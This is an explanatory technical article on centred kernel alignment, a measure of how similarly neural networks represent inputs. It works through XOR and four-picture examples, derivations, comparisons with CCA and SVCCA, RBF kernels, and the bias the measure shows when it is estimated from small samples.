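# Centred kernel alignment: measuring the similarity of neural network representations, and what dissimilar networks reveal about optimisation

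## Comparing two trained networks, and why the comparison bears on training

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two neural networks arrange the same inputs in their internal activity. Linear CKA, the usual version, gives 1 when one arrangement is a shifted, rotated, mirrored or uniformly resized copy of the other, and falls towards 0 as the two have less in common. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA as a tool for studying neural networks. The paper's first question for such a tool was whether networks of the same design learn similar representations when training starts from different random weights.

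If two training runs on the same task produce networks with quite different internal representations, the runs may have got stuck at different solutions, each unable to reach a better one. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a similarity score, and assessing it requires some terminology.

### Units, activations and representations

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as an image's pixel values into a score for each possible label. It consists of units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed simple function to the total. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. A common choice of fixed function is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output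 are called hidden layers. Researchers often use "weights" to mean all the adjustable numbers, including the constants.

XOR ("exclusive or") is a task small enough to work by hand. The network receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two hidden units are enough. In one solution, which we can call the difference network, the hidden units compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and the output is their sum. In another, the sum network, the hidden units compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. Both networks give the right answer on all four inputs.

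| Input (a, b) | Correct output | Difference network: hidden activations | Sum network: hidden activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

A representation is a matrix of one layer's activations over a fixed set of inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. Each network's representation here has four rows and two columns. A realistic one might have thousands of rows and hundreds of columns.

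Each row is a point in space, so a representation is also an arrangement of the inputs. The difference network maps (0, 0) and (1, 1) to the same point and keeps (0, 1) and (1, 0) apart. The sum network maps (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same point and places (0, 0) and (1, 1) furthest apart. Linear CKA between the two networks' representations is about 0.04.

Such splits also arise in networks that are trained rather than built by hand. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and found six distinct solutions in two families. For each solution they computed the Gram matrix, a table of the inner products between the activation vectors of every pair of inputs. Gram matrices from opposite families were nearly uncorrelated.

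### Training and the random seed

Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand. Training starts from random weights and a collection of examples with known answers, and it adjusts the weights to reduce the training loss, a single number for how wrong the network is on those examples. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, write it in a standard form:

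$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output on example i, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch between them. The last term, which many set-ups leave out, discourages large weights.

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. Each step computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For example, if a single weight w has loss (w − 3)², the slope at w = 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 0.6 and lowers the loss from 9 to 5.76. Repeating this brings w towards 3. The same rule applies to millions of weights, except that each step usually estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which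 is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

The starting weights and the order of the training examples are both chosen at random. A random seed is the number that initialises the computer's random number generator, so it determines both. Independently trained networks are networks trained on the same task from different seeds.

### Why the weights are a poor basis for comparison

Measuring the distance between the weights of two networks of the same design is a poor way to compare them, because the order of the units within a hidden layer is arbitrary. In the difference network, the weights into one hidden unit are (1, −1), those into the other are (−1, 1), and both output weights are 1. Written as one list, the weights are (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1). Swapping the two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list to (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1) but leaves the function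 exactly the same. The distance between the two lists is 4, which is greater than the distance from either to a network whose weights are all zero (about 2.4).

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, called parameter symmetries, which alter a network's weights but not its function. Reordering units is only one kind, but a layer of d units has d! orderings, and the counts for different layers multiply. For a network with three layers of 512 units, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the total at 10^3498, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. The random seed alone determines which of these copies a training run ends on. Two networks that learned the same function can therefore look unrelated in weight space simply because their units are ordered differently, as *Model Merging*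 (Crisostomi, 2026) explains.

Comparing representations avoids this problem. Reordering the units reorders the columns of the matrix but doesn't change the distances between rows, so a score that depends only on the Gram matrix cannot change. Kornblith and colleagues required any sensible similarity score to have this property.

### The loss landscape

The loss landscape is a surface whose height at each possible setting of the network's weights is the training loss. It has as many horizontal dimensions as the network has weights, so pictures of hills and valleys are only a rough guide. A minimum is a point from which no small change of weights lowers the loss. A global minimum has the lowest loss anywhere in the landscape, and minima with higher loss are called local. A low-loss region is a set of weight settings whose loss is close to the lowest attainable.

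The difference network and its swapped copy are both minima, but the loss rises along the straight line between them. Halfway along, the weights into the hidden units cancel to zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input, which is wrong for two of the four. With squared error as the penalty and no term for large weights, the loss is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. The same thing happens in larger networks. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the line between two reordered copies of a trained network tends to cross a high loss barrier.

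Ainsworth and colleagues define the loss barrier on such a line as the highest loss along it minus the average of the losses at its ends. But a straight line is only one path between two networks. If the difference network has a third hidden unit whose output weight is zero, this spare unit has no effect, so its incoming weights can change until they match those of unit one. Output weight can then move gradually from unit one to the spare without changing the network's output. Unit one can then replace unit two in the same way, and unit two can replace the spare, which completes the swap with the loss at zero throughout. Strictly, then, a barrier is a rise in loss that every path between two networks must cross, and experimenters can only report the rise on the best path they have found.

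Saddle points matter as well as minima and barriers, because training can become very slow near a saddle even when no barrier is in the way. At a saddle point the slope is zero, as at a minimum, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Brea, Simsek and colleagues (2019) constructed smooth paths between copies of a network whose units are in a different order. Along these paths, the weights of two units meet and change places, and the points where they meet are saddles with flat directions around them. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), early work that drew an analogy with disordered magnets suggested that saddles dominate in high dimensions and that poor local minima become exponentially rare.

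### Solutions that exist and solutions that training reaches

Gradient descent may fail to find a good setting of the weights even when one exists. He, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). They trained two plain image classifiers, with 18 and 34 layers, on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The deeper network should have been able to do at least as well on those images, because it would compute exactly what the smaller one does if the trained 18 layers were copied into it and the remaining layers were set to pass their input on unchanged.

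Training did not achieve this. The 34-layer network had the higher training error throughout, and its error on held-out images was 28.54%, against 27.94% for the shallower network. He and colleagues then added shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past the next couple of layers and add it to their output. The shortcuts required no extra weights, and the 34-layer network's error on held-out images fell to 25.03%. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause of the plain network's higher error, because they had checked that the signals passing through it stayed at healthy sizes. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly.

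A solution is reachable if a given training procedure finds it from ordinary starting weights, so reachability depends on both the procedure and the network's design. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) study a case where the obstacle is a local minimum. One small ReLU network supplies the correct answers and a second learns to imitate it, so a perfect solution is certain to exist. SGD can still settle into local minima that fall short of it, but does so less often as the learning network gets more units. Much less is certain for realistic networks. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) lists as a key open question how the training procedure affects which solutions it finds and where they lie relative to one another.

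### From a low score to a failure of training

Yang and colleagues trained thousands of networks and measured, among other things, the CKA and mode connectivity between networks trained in the same way. Mode connectivity describes the loss landscape by measuring whether a search finds a low-loss path between two networks. Test accuracy (the share of new examples a network gets right) was highest where the networks were similar and well connected. They also expected good connectivity to indicate that training can explore the landscape without getting stuck at a saddle point or in a bad minimum.

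It is tempting to run this backwards, from dissimilar networks to barriers and from barriers to a missed opportunity. Spelled out, that inference has four steps:

1. A low score reflects a real difference in how the two networks arrange their inputs.
2. That difference means that training found different solutions, and not two encodings of one function.
3. High loss separates those solutions.
4. The separation kept training from a lower loss that it could have had.

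The first step is about measurement. CKA is a formula applied to a sample of inputs, and either the formula or the sample could make the score misleading. The relevant evidence is algebra, checks on how the score changes as the number of inputs grows, and experiments that make a known change to a representation and test whether the score changes in proportion. Calling a score of 0.6 low also requires knowing what ordinary pairs of independently trained networks score.

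The second step requires comparing the functions themselves, including on inputs outside the training set. The difference network and the sum network agree on all four XOR inputs, but at (0.5, 0.5) one outputs 0 and the other 1, so they are different solutions. This cannot be inferred from their score of 0.04. One can test whether a low score could arise without any difference in function by changing a single network's weights in ways that provably preserve what it computes, then measuring how far the score drops. Reordering the units never lowers the score, but other parameter symmetries need to be checked one by one.

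Evidence on the third step comes from searching for a path of low loss between two networks. Finding one shows that no barrier separates them, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor.

The last step is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, which a map of the landscape cannot settle. The difference network and its swapped copy both have zero loss, so whatever lies between them did not leave either run with a higher final loss. Supporting the claim would take a case like the 34-layer network, where a lower loss is known to exist, and a change to training that reaches that loss. *Training the Untrainable* (Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues, 2024) describes a change of the right type, called guidance, which adds a term to a network's loss that rewards high CKA with a second, fixed network. Some of the paper's networks overfit, doing well on the training examples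 and badly on new ones, and these have little bearing on a missed lower training loss. The relevant networks are those that underfit, with a training loss that stays high. Even there, an improvement would not show whether guidance had moved the network past a barrier or only sped up a slow descent.

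## How centred kernel alignment is computed

Four pictures are enough to work through the calculation: a cat by day, a cat by night, a dog by day and a dog by night. Suppose the layer under study in network A has two units. One outputs 4 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and the other outputs 2 by day and 0 by night. In network B, the animal unit outputs 2 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and the time unit outputs 4 by day and 0 by night. Either network's activations are enough to determine both the animal and the time of day, and the networks differ only in the relative size of the two units' outputs.

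### From activations to a score

The first step is to centre each column of the representation, which means subtracting a unit's average activation from each of its activations. A's animal unit averages 2 over the four pictures, so its activations of 4, 4, 0 and 0 become 2, 2, −2 and −2.

| Picture | Network A, centred (animal, time) | Network B, centred (animal, time) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, day | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
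| Cat, night | 2, −1 | 1, −2 |
| Dog, day | −2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Dog, night | −2, −1 | −1, −2 |

So A codes the animal at strength 2 and the time at strength 1, and B does the reverse. We call the two centred matrices X and Y.

Next come the Gram matrices, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, where ᵀ means exchanging a matrix's rows and columns. Each entry is the inner product of two pictures' rows: multiply the matching activations and add. For the two cats in network A this gives 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. With the pictures in the order of the table, the full matrices are

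$$XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & -3 & -5\\ 3 & 5 & -5 & -3\\ -3 & -5 & 5 & 3\\ -5 & -3 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 & 3 & -5\\ -3 & 5 & -5 & 3\\ 3 & -5 & 5 & -3\\ -5 & 3 & -3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The networks disagree about the two cats, for example: the entry is 3 in A and −3 in B.

The third step measures how far the two matrices agree by taking their inner product. Multiply each entry of one by the matching entry of the other, and add everything up. Every row contributes 25 − 9 − 9 + 25 = 32, so the total is 128. Dividing by (n − 1)², where n is the number of inputs, gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), here 128/9 or about 14.2. The usual formula is

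$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I_n - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

K and L are the two Gram matrices, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and **1** is a column of ones. Multiplying by H centres the data by subtracting averages, so the formula gives the same answer whether or not the columns were centred first.

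HSIC can't serve as a similarity score yet, because it depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation in A would multiply its Gram matrix, and so the HSIC, by 4. CKA divides this out:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) \,\Big/\, \sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}$$

The inner product of XXᵀ with itself is 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272, and the inner product of YYᵀ with itself is also 272. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel, so CKA is 128/272 = 0.47. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, points out that if each centred Gram matrix is unrolled into a list of numbers, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Here the angle is about 62 degrees.

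Without centring, the same calculation on the raw activations (4 or 0, 2 or 0) gives 0.64 instead of 0.47. Adding a large constant to every activation in both networks would push the uncentred score towards 1, even though the networks would distinguish the four pictures no better than before.

### Comparing units instead of inputs

The inner product of the Gram matrices runs over pairs of inputs. It also equals a sum over pairs of units, one unit from each network:

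$$\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^\top X\,X^\top Y) = \lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2$$

The middle step uses the fact that moving a matrix from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged. The last expression is a squared Frobenius norm, which is just the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Each entry of YᵀX multiplies one unit of B by one unit of A, input by input, and adds up the results. For centred columns, that is n − 1 times the covariance of the two units. Linear CKA is therefore

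$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

In the example, the dot product of the two animal units is 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, that of the two time units is also 8, and that of an animal unit and a time unit is 0. The numerator is therefore 8² + 8² = 128, as before. XᵀX has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(16² + 4²) = √272, and YᵀY has the same norm.

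The same formula gives the score of 0.04 between the difference network and the sum network for XOR. Only two of the four pairs of units vary together. Each of these adds (−0.25)² to the numerator, for a total of 0.125, and the denominator is about 2.86.

This form also shows why the score stays between 0 and 1. A sum of squares cannot be negative, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality (the rule that no cosine exceeds 1) sets the upper limit. The score is 1 only when the two centred Gram matrices are proportional, and 0 when every unit in one network is uncorrelated with every unit in the other.

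Representations with a linear CKA of 0 can still be related. For example, one network might have a single unit with activations 1, −1 and 0 on three inputs, and another a single unit with activations 1, 1 and 0. The second unit's activations are the squares of the first's, yet linear CKA between them is 0. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) explains that a value of zero for the equivalent statistical measure rules out a linear relationship, but rules out other kinds of dependence only if the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution.

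When each representation has only one unit, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. Two units with a correlation of 0.7 therefore have a CKA of 0.49, so a middling score can correspond to a fairly strong correlation.

For 10,000 inputs and 512 units per layer, each Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while YᵀX has about 262,000. With YᵀX, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square. In *SOTAlign*, Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) count this as an advantage when CKA is used as a training loss, because such training uses large batches. But they objected to using CKA for their own problem, matching image models to text models, because a high CKA forces one Gram matrix to resemble the other closely and they wanted a looser constraint.

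### Comparing distances

Linear CKA depends only on the distances between inputs, because multiplying the table of squared pairwise distances by −½ and centring its rows and columns gives exactly the centred Gram matrix. Alvarez (2026) proves this identity in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*.

For the first row of A's matrix, the squared distances from the cat by day to the four pictures are 0, 4, 16 and 20. Multiplying by −½ gives 0, −2, −8 and −10. In the full table, every row and column averages −5, as does the table as a whole, so centring adds 5 to each entry. The result is 5, 3, −3 and −5, matching the first row of XXᵀ.

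Neuroscientists have long used representational similarity analysis to compare brains and models through tables of distances. *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025) shows that the version using squared distances and cosine similarity is identical to linear CKA once the tables are centred. Without centring, the two can differ a good deal, because distances are never negative and uncentred tables therefore tend to look alike even when the networks differ. In Williams's three-input example, CKA is 0 and the uncentred comparison gives about 1/3. The pair of units above, with activations 1, −1, 0 and 1, 1, 0, gives the same values.

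### Where the formula came from

CKA began as a way to choose a kernel. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The simplest is the ordinary inner product, called the linear kernel. Some learning algorithms use the training data only through a kernel, so their performance depends heavily on which one is chosen. In 2001, Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues proposed the first version of the score in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*. They used the cosine between two Gram matrices as a quick test of whether a kernel suits a task. For a two-class problem, they compared the kernel's Gram matrix with an ideal one whose entries are 1 for pairs of inputs in the same class and −1 for pairs in different classes. They did not centre either matrix.

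Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, found that leaving out the centring step could badly distort the score. In their simplest example, a share α of the data sits at one point and belongs to the first class, and the rest sits at another point and belongs to the second. The score should be 1, because the kernel separates the classes perfectly. With the kernel they chose (the inner product plus 1), the uncentred score is √(α² + (1 − α)²), which falls to 0.71 when the classes are equally common. The centred score is 1 for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

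They then measured how well each score correlated with the accuracy of various kernels on five real data sets. On Splice, the correlation was 0.95 for the centred score and −0.45 for the uncentred one, so the uncentred score tended to be higher for less accurate kernels. Centring helped less on the other data sets, and it hardly mattered on German (0.944 against 0.939).

Linear CKA is the same quantity as an older statistic, the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier described in 1976 as a correlation between two whole tables of measurements. *Multivariate data analysis* (2008) presents the RV coefficient as the extension of the squared correlation to several variables at once. *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues, 2005) introduced HSIC, whose formula is nearly the same as CKA's, as a test of whether two sets of variables are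 independent. With certain kernels, an HSIC of 0 over the whole population implies independence, but the linear kernel does not guarantee this.

The formula therefore already existed when Kornblith and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2019. Most of their argument is about which changes to a representation a similarity score should ignore.

### Which changes leave the score alone

Adding a constant to a unit's activations does not change the CKA value, because centring removes the constant. Rotating or reflecting the activation vectors does not change it either. This replaces X with XU, where U is a square matrix with UUᵀ = I, so the new Gram matrix is XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Reordering the units is a special case of this. Multiplying all activations by the same number c multiplies the Gram matrix by c², which cancels in the division. The two networks can also have different numbers of units,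 because both Gram matrices have one row and one column per input.

Stretching some units more than others changes the CKA score. Halving the activations of A's animal unit and doubling those of its time unit turns A's representation into B's, and the score between the two is 0.47. This change is an invertible linear map, which replaces each unit with a weighted mix of the units and can be undone by a second mix. It turns X into XM for some invertible matrix M. CKA generally changes under such maps unless they consist only of rotation, mirroring and uniform scaling.

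There is a good argument that a similarity score should ignore all of them. If X becomes XA and the next layer's weight matrix changes from W to A⁻¹W, their product is still XW, so the network's output doesn't change. In the example, doubling the next layer's weights on the animal unit and halving those on the time unit keeps the output the same. Raghu and colleagues made this argument in 2017 when they proposed an earlier score for comparing networks.

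Kornblith and colleagues gave several reasons why a similarity score should not be invariant to every invertible linear map, one of which is a theorem. Suppose a score s stays the same when its first argument is multiplied by any invertible matrix A, so that s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z). Let X and Y be two representations of n inputs by p units, both of rank n, meaning that no input's row is a weighted sum of the other rows. This requires at least as many units as inputs. Then X and Y have the same similarity to every representation Z, that is, s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

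The proof starts by adding rows to X until it is a square invertible matrix X′, and doing the same with Y to get Y′. If A = X′⁻¹Y′, then X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. Since multiplying by A does not change the score, X and Y must have the same score when each is compared with Z. Replacing Y with Z shows that comparing X with Z gives the same score as comparing Z with itself, so any two sufficiently wide representations look like a perfect match.

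Centring lowers the threshold by one, so for four pictures it is three units. If two networks each have three units with random activations on the four pictures, linear combinations of each network's units can produce any centred pattern over those pictures, unless the centred activations happen to be linearly dependent. A fully invariant score therefore rates the two networks as identical.

The theorem matters in practice because layers can be very wide. In one design that Kornblith and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the first layers have 96 units at every position of a 32 × 32 image, or 98,304 activations per image. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a fully invariant score would need more images than the whole training set contains.

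More inputs would fix that, at least in principle, but they would not address the other reasons, which concern training. Gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions in its input. Even a linear model learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and if training stops early, the scale of those directions affects the solution it reaches. However, if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of a layer's activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs.

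Kornblith and colleagues also saw evidence that scale carries information. They compared the principal components of a layer, the directions in which its activations vary most, in pairs of networks trained independently on CIFAR-10. The largest components were similar in the two networks. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these components, and the distances are useful in methods that transfer the style of one picture to another. A fully invariant score gives the same value to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest.

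A score that is unchanged by rotations and by rescaling individual units is also unchanged by every invertible linear map, so the theorem applies to it too. This is because any invertible linear map is a rotation (possibly with mirroring), followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation. Mutual information, a general measure of how much information one variable gives about another, is even less suitable because it is unchanged by every invertible transformation, linear or not. In a network whose layers are all invertible, it takes the same value for every pair of layers.

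These are sound reasons for a tool meant to study how networks train, but they don't answer the original objection that the network's output stays the same. The score of 0.47 between A and B correctly indicates that the two networks arrange the pictures differently, but it doesn't show whether the next layer has compensated. There is also evidence against treating the size of a direction as its importance. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined the first half of one trained image classifier to the second half of another with a single linear layer. When they restricted how many directions could pass through that layer, they found that the size of a principal component did not correspond directly to how much information it held.

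### CKA as a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis

When Kornblith and colleagues wrote, the main alternative was canonical correlation analysis (CCA), whose score doesn't change under any invertible linear map of either network's activations. CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each network so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until there are as many pairs as units in the narrower network. One common summary is the average of the squared correlations. For networks A and B, the first pair could be the two animal units and the second pair the two time units. Both correlations are 1, so CCA gives 1.

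Writing both scores in terms of eigenvectors shows how they are related. An eigenvector of XXᵀ is a pattern over the inputs, with one number per input, that the matrix multiplies by a constant called the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is proportional to the variance in the representation that follows the pattern. A's Gram matrix has two eigenvectors with eigenvalues above zero: the cat-or-dog pattern (½, ½, −½, −½), with eigenvalue 16, and the day-or-night pattern (½, −½, ½, −½), with eigenvalue 4. B has the same patterns with the eigenvalues swapped.

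A Gram matrix is the sum of its patterns, each weighted by its eigenvalue. Write $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ for the patterns and eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for those of YYᵀ:

$$XX^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\, u_i u_i^\top, \qquad YY^\top = \sum_j \mu_j\, v_j v_j^\top$$

The inner product of $u_i u_i^\top$ with $v_j v_j^\top$ is the squared overlap $\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$. Taking the inner product of the two sums term by term therefore gives

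$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}, \qquad \mathrm{CCA} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \sum_j \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2$$

where p₁ is the number of units in the narrower network. The overlaps are the same in both formulas. CCA counts every pattern equally, and CKA weights each overlap by how much variance the pattern has in both networks. For A and B, CKA's numerator is 16 × 4 + 4 × 16 = 128, and CCA is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

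Linear regression falls in between. It asks what share of the variance in X a linear function of Y can predict, which comes to

$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_i\, \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

Only the variance of X counts here, so the answer depends on which network is predicting which.

Besides the problem in the theorem, CCA's equal treatment of all patterns tends to put too much emphasis on weak, noisy directions, as Csiszárik and colleagues describe. Two earlier scores were designed to correct this while keeping the rest of CCA. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Raghu and colleagues proposed, first discards the smallest principal components of each representation, keeping enough to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. Projection-weighted CCA instead takes a weighted average of the correlations, with more weight on mixes that account for more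 of one network's activations.

In the four-picture example, if the strengths are s and 1 in A and the reverse in B, CKA is 2s²/(s⁴ + 1). It equals 1 at s = 1, 0.74 at 1.5, 0.47 at 2 (the original gap) and 0.22 at 3. At 10 it is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, even though each network still encodes both facts about every picture without error. The fall is steep because the eigenvalues are squares of the strengths and the formula multiplies eigenvalues together.

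For contrast, a third network, Network C, has only one unit, which codes the animal and does not depend on the time of day.

| Networks compared | CCA | SVCCA (99% of variance) | Linear regression | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, strengths 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| A and B, strengths 10 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| A (strengths 2 and 1) and C | 1 | 1 | 0.80 (predicting A from C) | 0.97 |

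A's CKA score is far higher with C, which has lost half of the information, than with B, which has all of it. This is because of the weighting: animal accounts for 80% of A's variance, and squaring raises its share of the score further. CCA doesn't detect the loss because it compares only as many directions as the narrower network has units. Regression detects it when predicting A from C, but predicting C from A would give a score of 1.

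SVCCA drops from 1 to 0 because of its 99% variance cut-off. At strengths 10 and 1, the stronger pattern accounts for 100/101 of the variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA keeps only the animal pattern in A and only the time pattern in B, which have nothing in common. At strengths 9.9 and 1, it would keep both patterns and return 1. CKA has no such abrupt change, which is a practical advantage. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether another weighting of the overlaps would be better still.

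### Other kernels

Everything so far has used the linear kernel. Replacing the inner product with another kernel changes the entries of K and L and leaves the rest of the calculation as it was. The usual alternative is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. As Williams describes it, the kernel keeps differences among small distances and flattens those among large ones, so "far" and "very far" count as nearly the same. Because the kernel depends only on distance, rotations still don't change the score. Uniform scaling would change it if σ were fixed, so Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, which scales with the activations.

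An RBF kernel can pick up relationships that the linear kernel misses. For the unit with activations 1, −1, 0 and the unit with their squares, linear CKA is 0, but RBF CKA with σ at the median distance is 0.26. The price is an extra setting, and the setting can matter. For networks A and B at strengths 2 and 1, the median distance is 4 in both, and the score runs as follows:

| Bandwidth, as a multiple of the median distance | RBF CKA between A and B |
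|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.47 |

At the smallest bandwidth, each picture counts as similar to itself and almost nothing else in both networks, so their Gram matrices look alike and the score is close to 1. The same would happen with any two networks that give each input a distinct representation, so a high score at a very small bandwidth is not evidence of similarity.

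As the bandwidth σ grows, the RBF score converges to the linear one. Alvarez proved that this always happens in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*. The RBF kernel is exp(−u), where u is the squared distance between two inputs' representations divided by 2σ². When σ is large, u is small and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u. Centring removes the 1 and turns the −u term into the centred linear Gram matrix divided by σ². Normalising then removes the factor of 1/σ². The proof depends on centring. Alvarez gives an example with two inputs in which the uncentred linear score is 3/√14, about 0.80, while the uncentred RBF score is 1 at every bandwidth.

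The same paper shows how large a bandwidth has to be for this to happen. The bound depends on ρ, the largest distance between any two inputs divided by the median distance, taking the larger value if the two representations differ. If σ is measured in multiples of the median distance and is at least half of ρ, the RBF and linear scores differ by at most a constant times (ρ/σ)². For A and B, ρ is 4.47/4, or about 1.12, and in the table the two scores are already within 0.01 of each other at a bandwidth of 1. Alvarez advises choosing a bandwidth below ρ to capture something that the linear kernel does not. In representations with very many units, distances between inputs tend to be nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1 and the bandwidth has to be below roughly the median distance.

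Kornblith and colleagues tried bandwidths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median, all within that range, and still found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. They used the linear kernel from then on. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) calls the use of the linear kernel "virtually ubiquitous" and attributes this to those early comparisons.

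## Estimating the score from a limited number of inputs

A CKA score always comes from a sample of inputs, because nobody can run a network on every input it might receive. When the sample is small and the layer has many units, the standard formula gives high scores even to networks that have nothing in common.

### Why unrelated networks can score highly

Suppose two layers have p units each, and every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The two layers are unrelated, so their score should be 0.

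Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the inner product of an input's activations with themselves, a sum of p squares that comes to about p. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products that are as often negative as positive, so it averages 0 and has a typical size of √p. With 2,048 units, the diagonal entries are about 2,048 and the others about 45. Both networks' Gram matrices therefore have much larger entries on the diagonal than off it, and this shared pattern raises their CKA score.

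With n inputs, the diagonals contribute about np² to the inner product of the two Gram matrices, and the other products roughly cancel. The inner product of either matrix with itself is np² from the diagonal plus about n²p from the squares of the other entries. Centring changes these totals only slightly, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np^2}{np^2 + n^2p} = \frac{p}{n+p}$$

| Inputs | Score of unrelated layers, 512 units | Score of unrelated layers, 2,048 units |
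|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that REEF, a method used in practice to check whether one language model derives from another, computes CKA on 200 inputs. At that sample size, two unrelated Gaussian layers of 4,096 units would score 0.95. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025) found in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* that CKA with an RBF kernel also rises with dimension when the points in two Gaussian clouds don't correspond.

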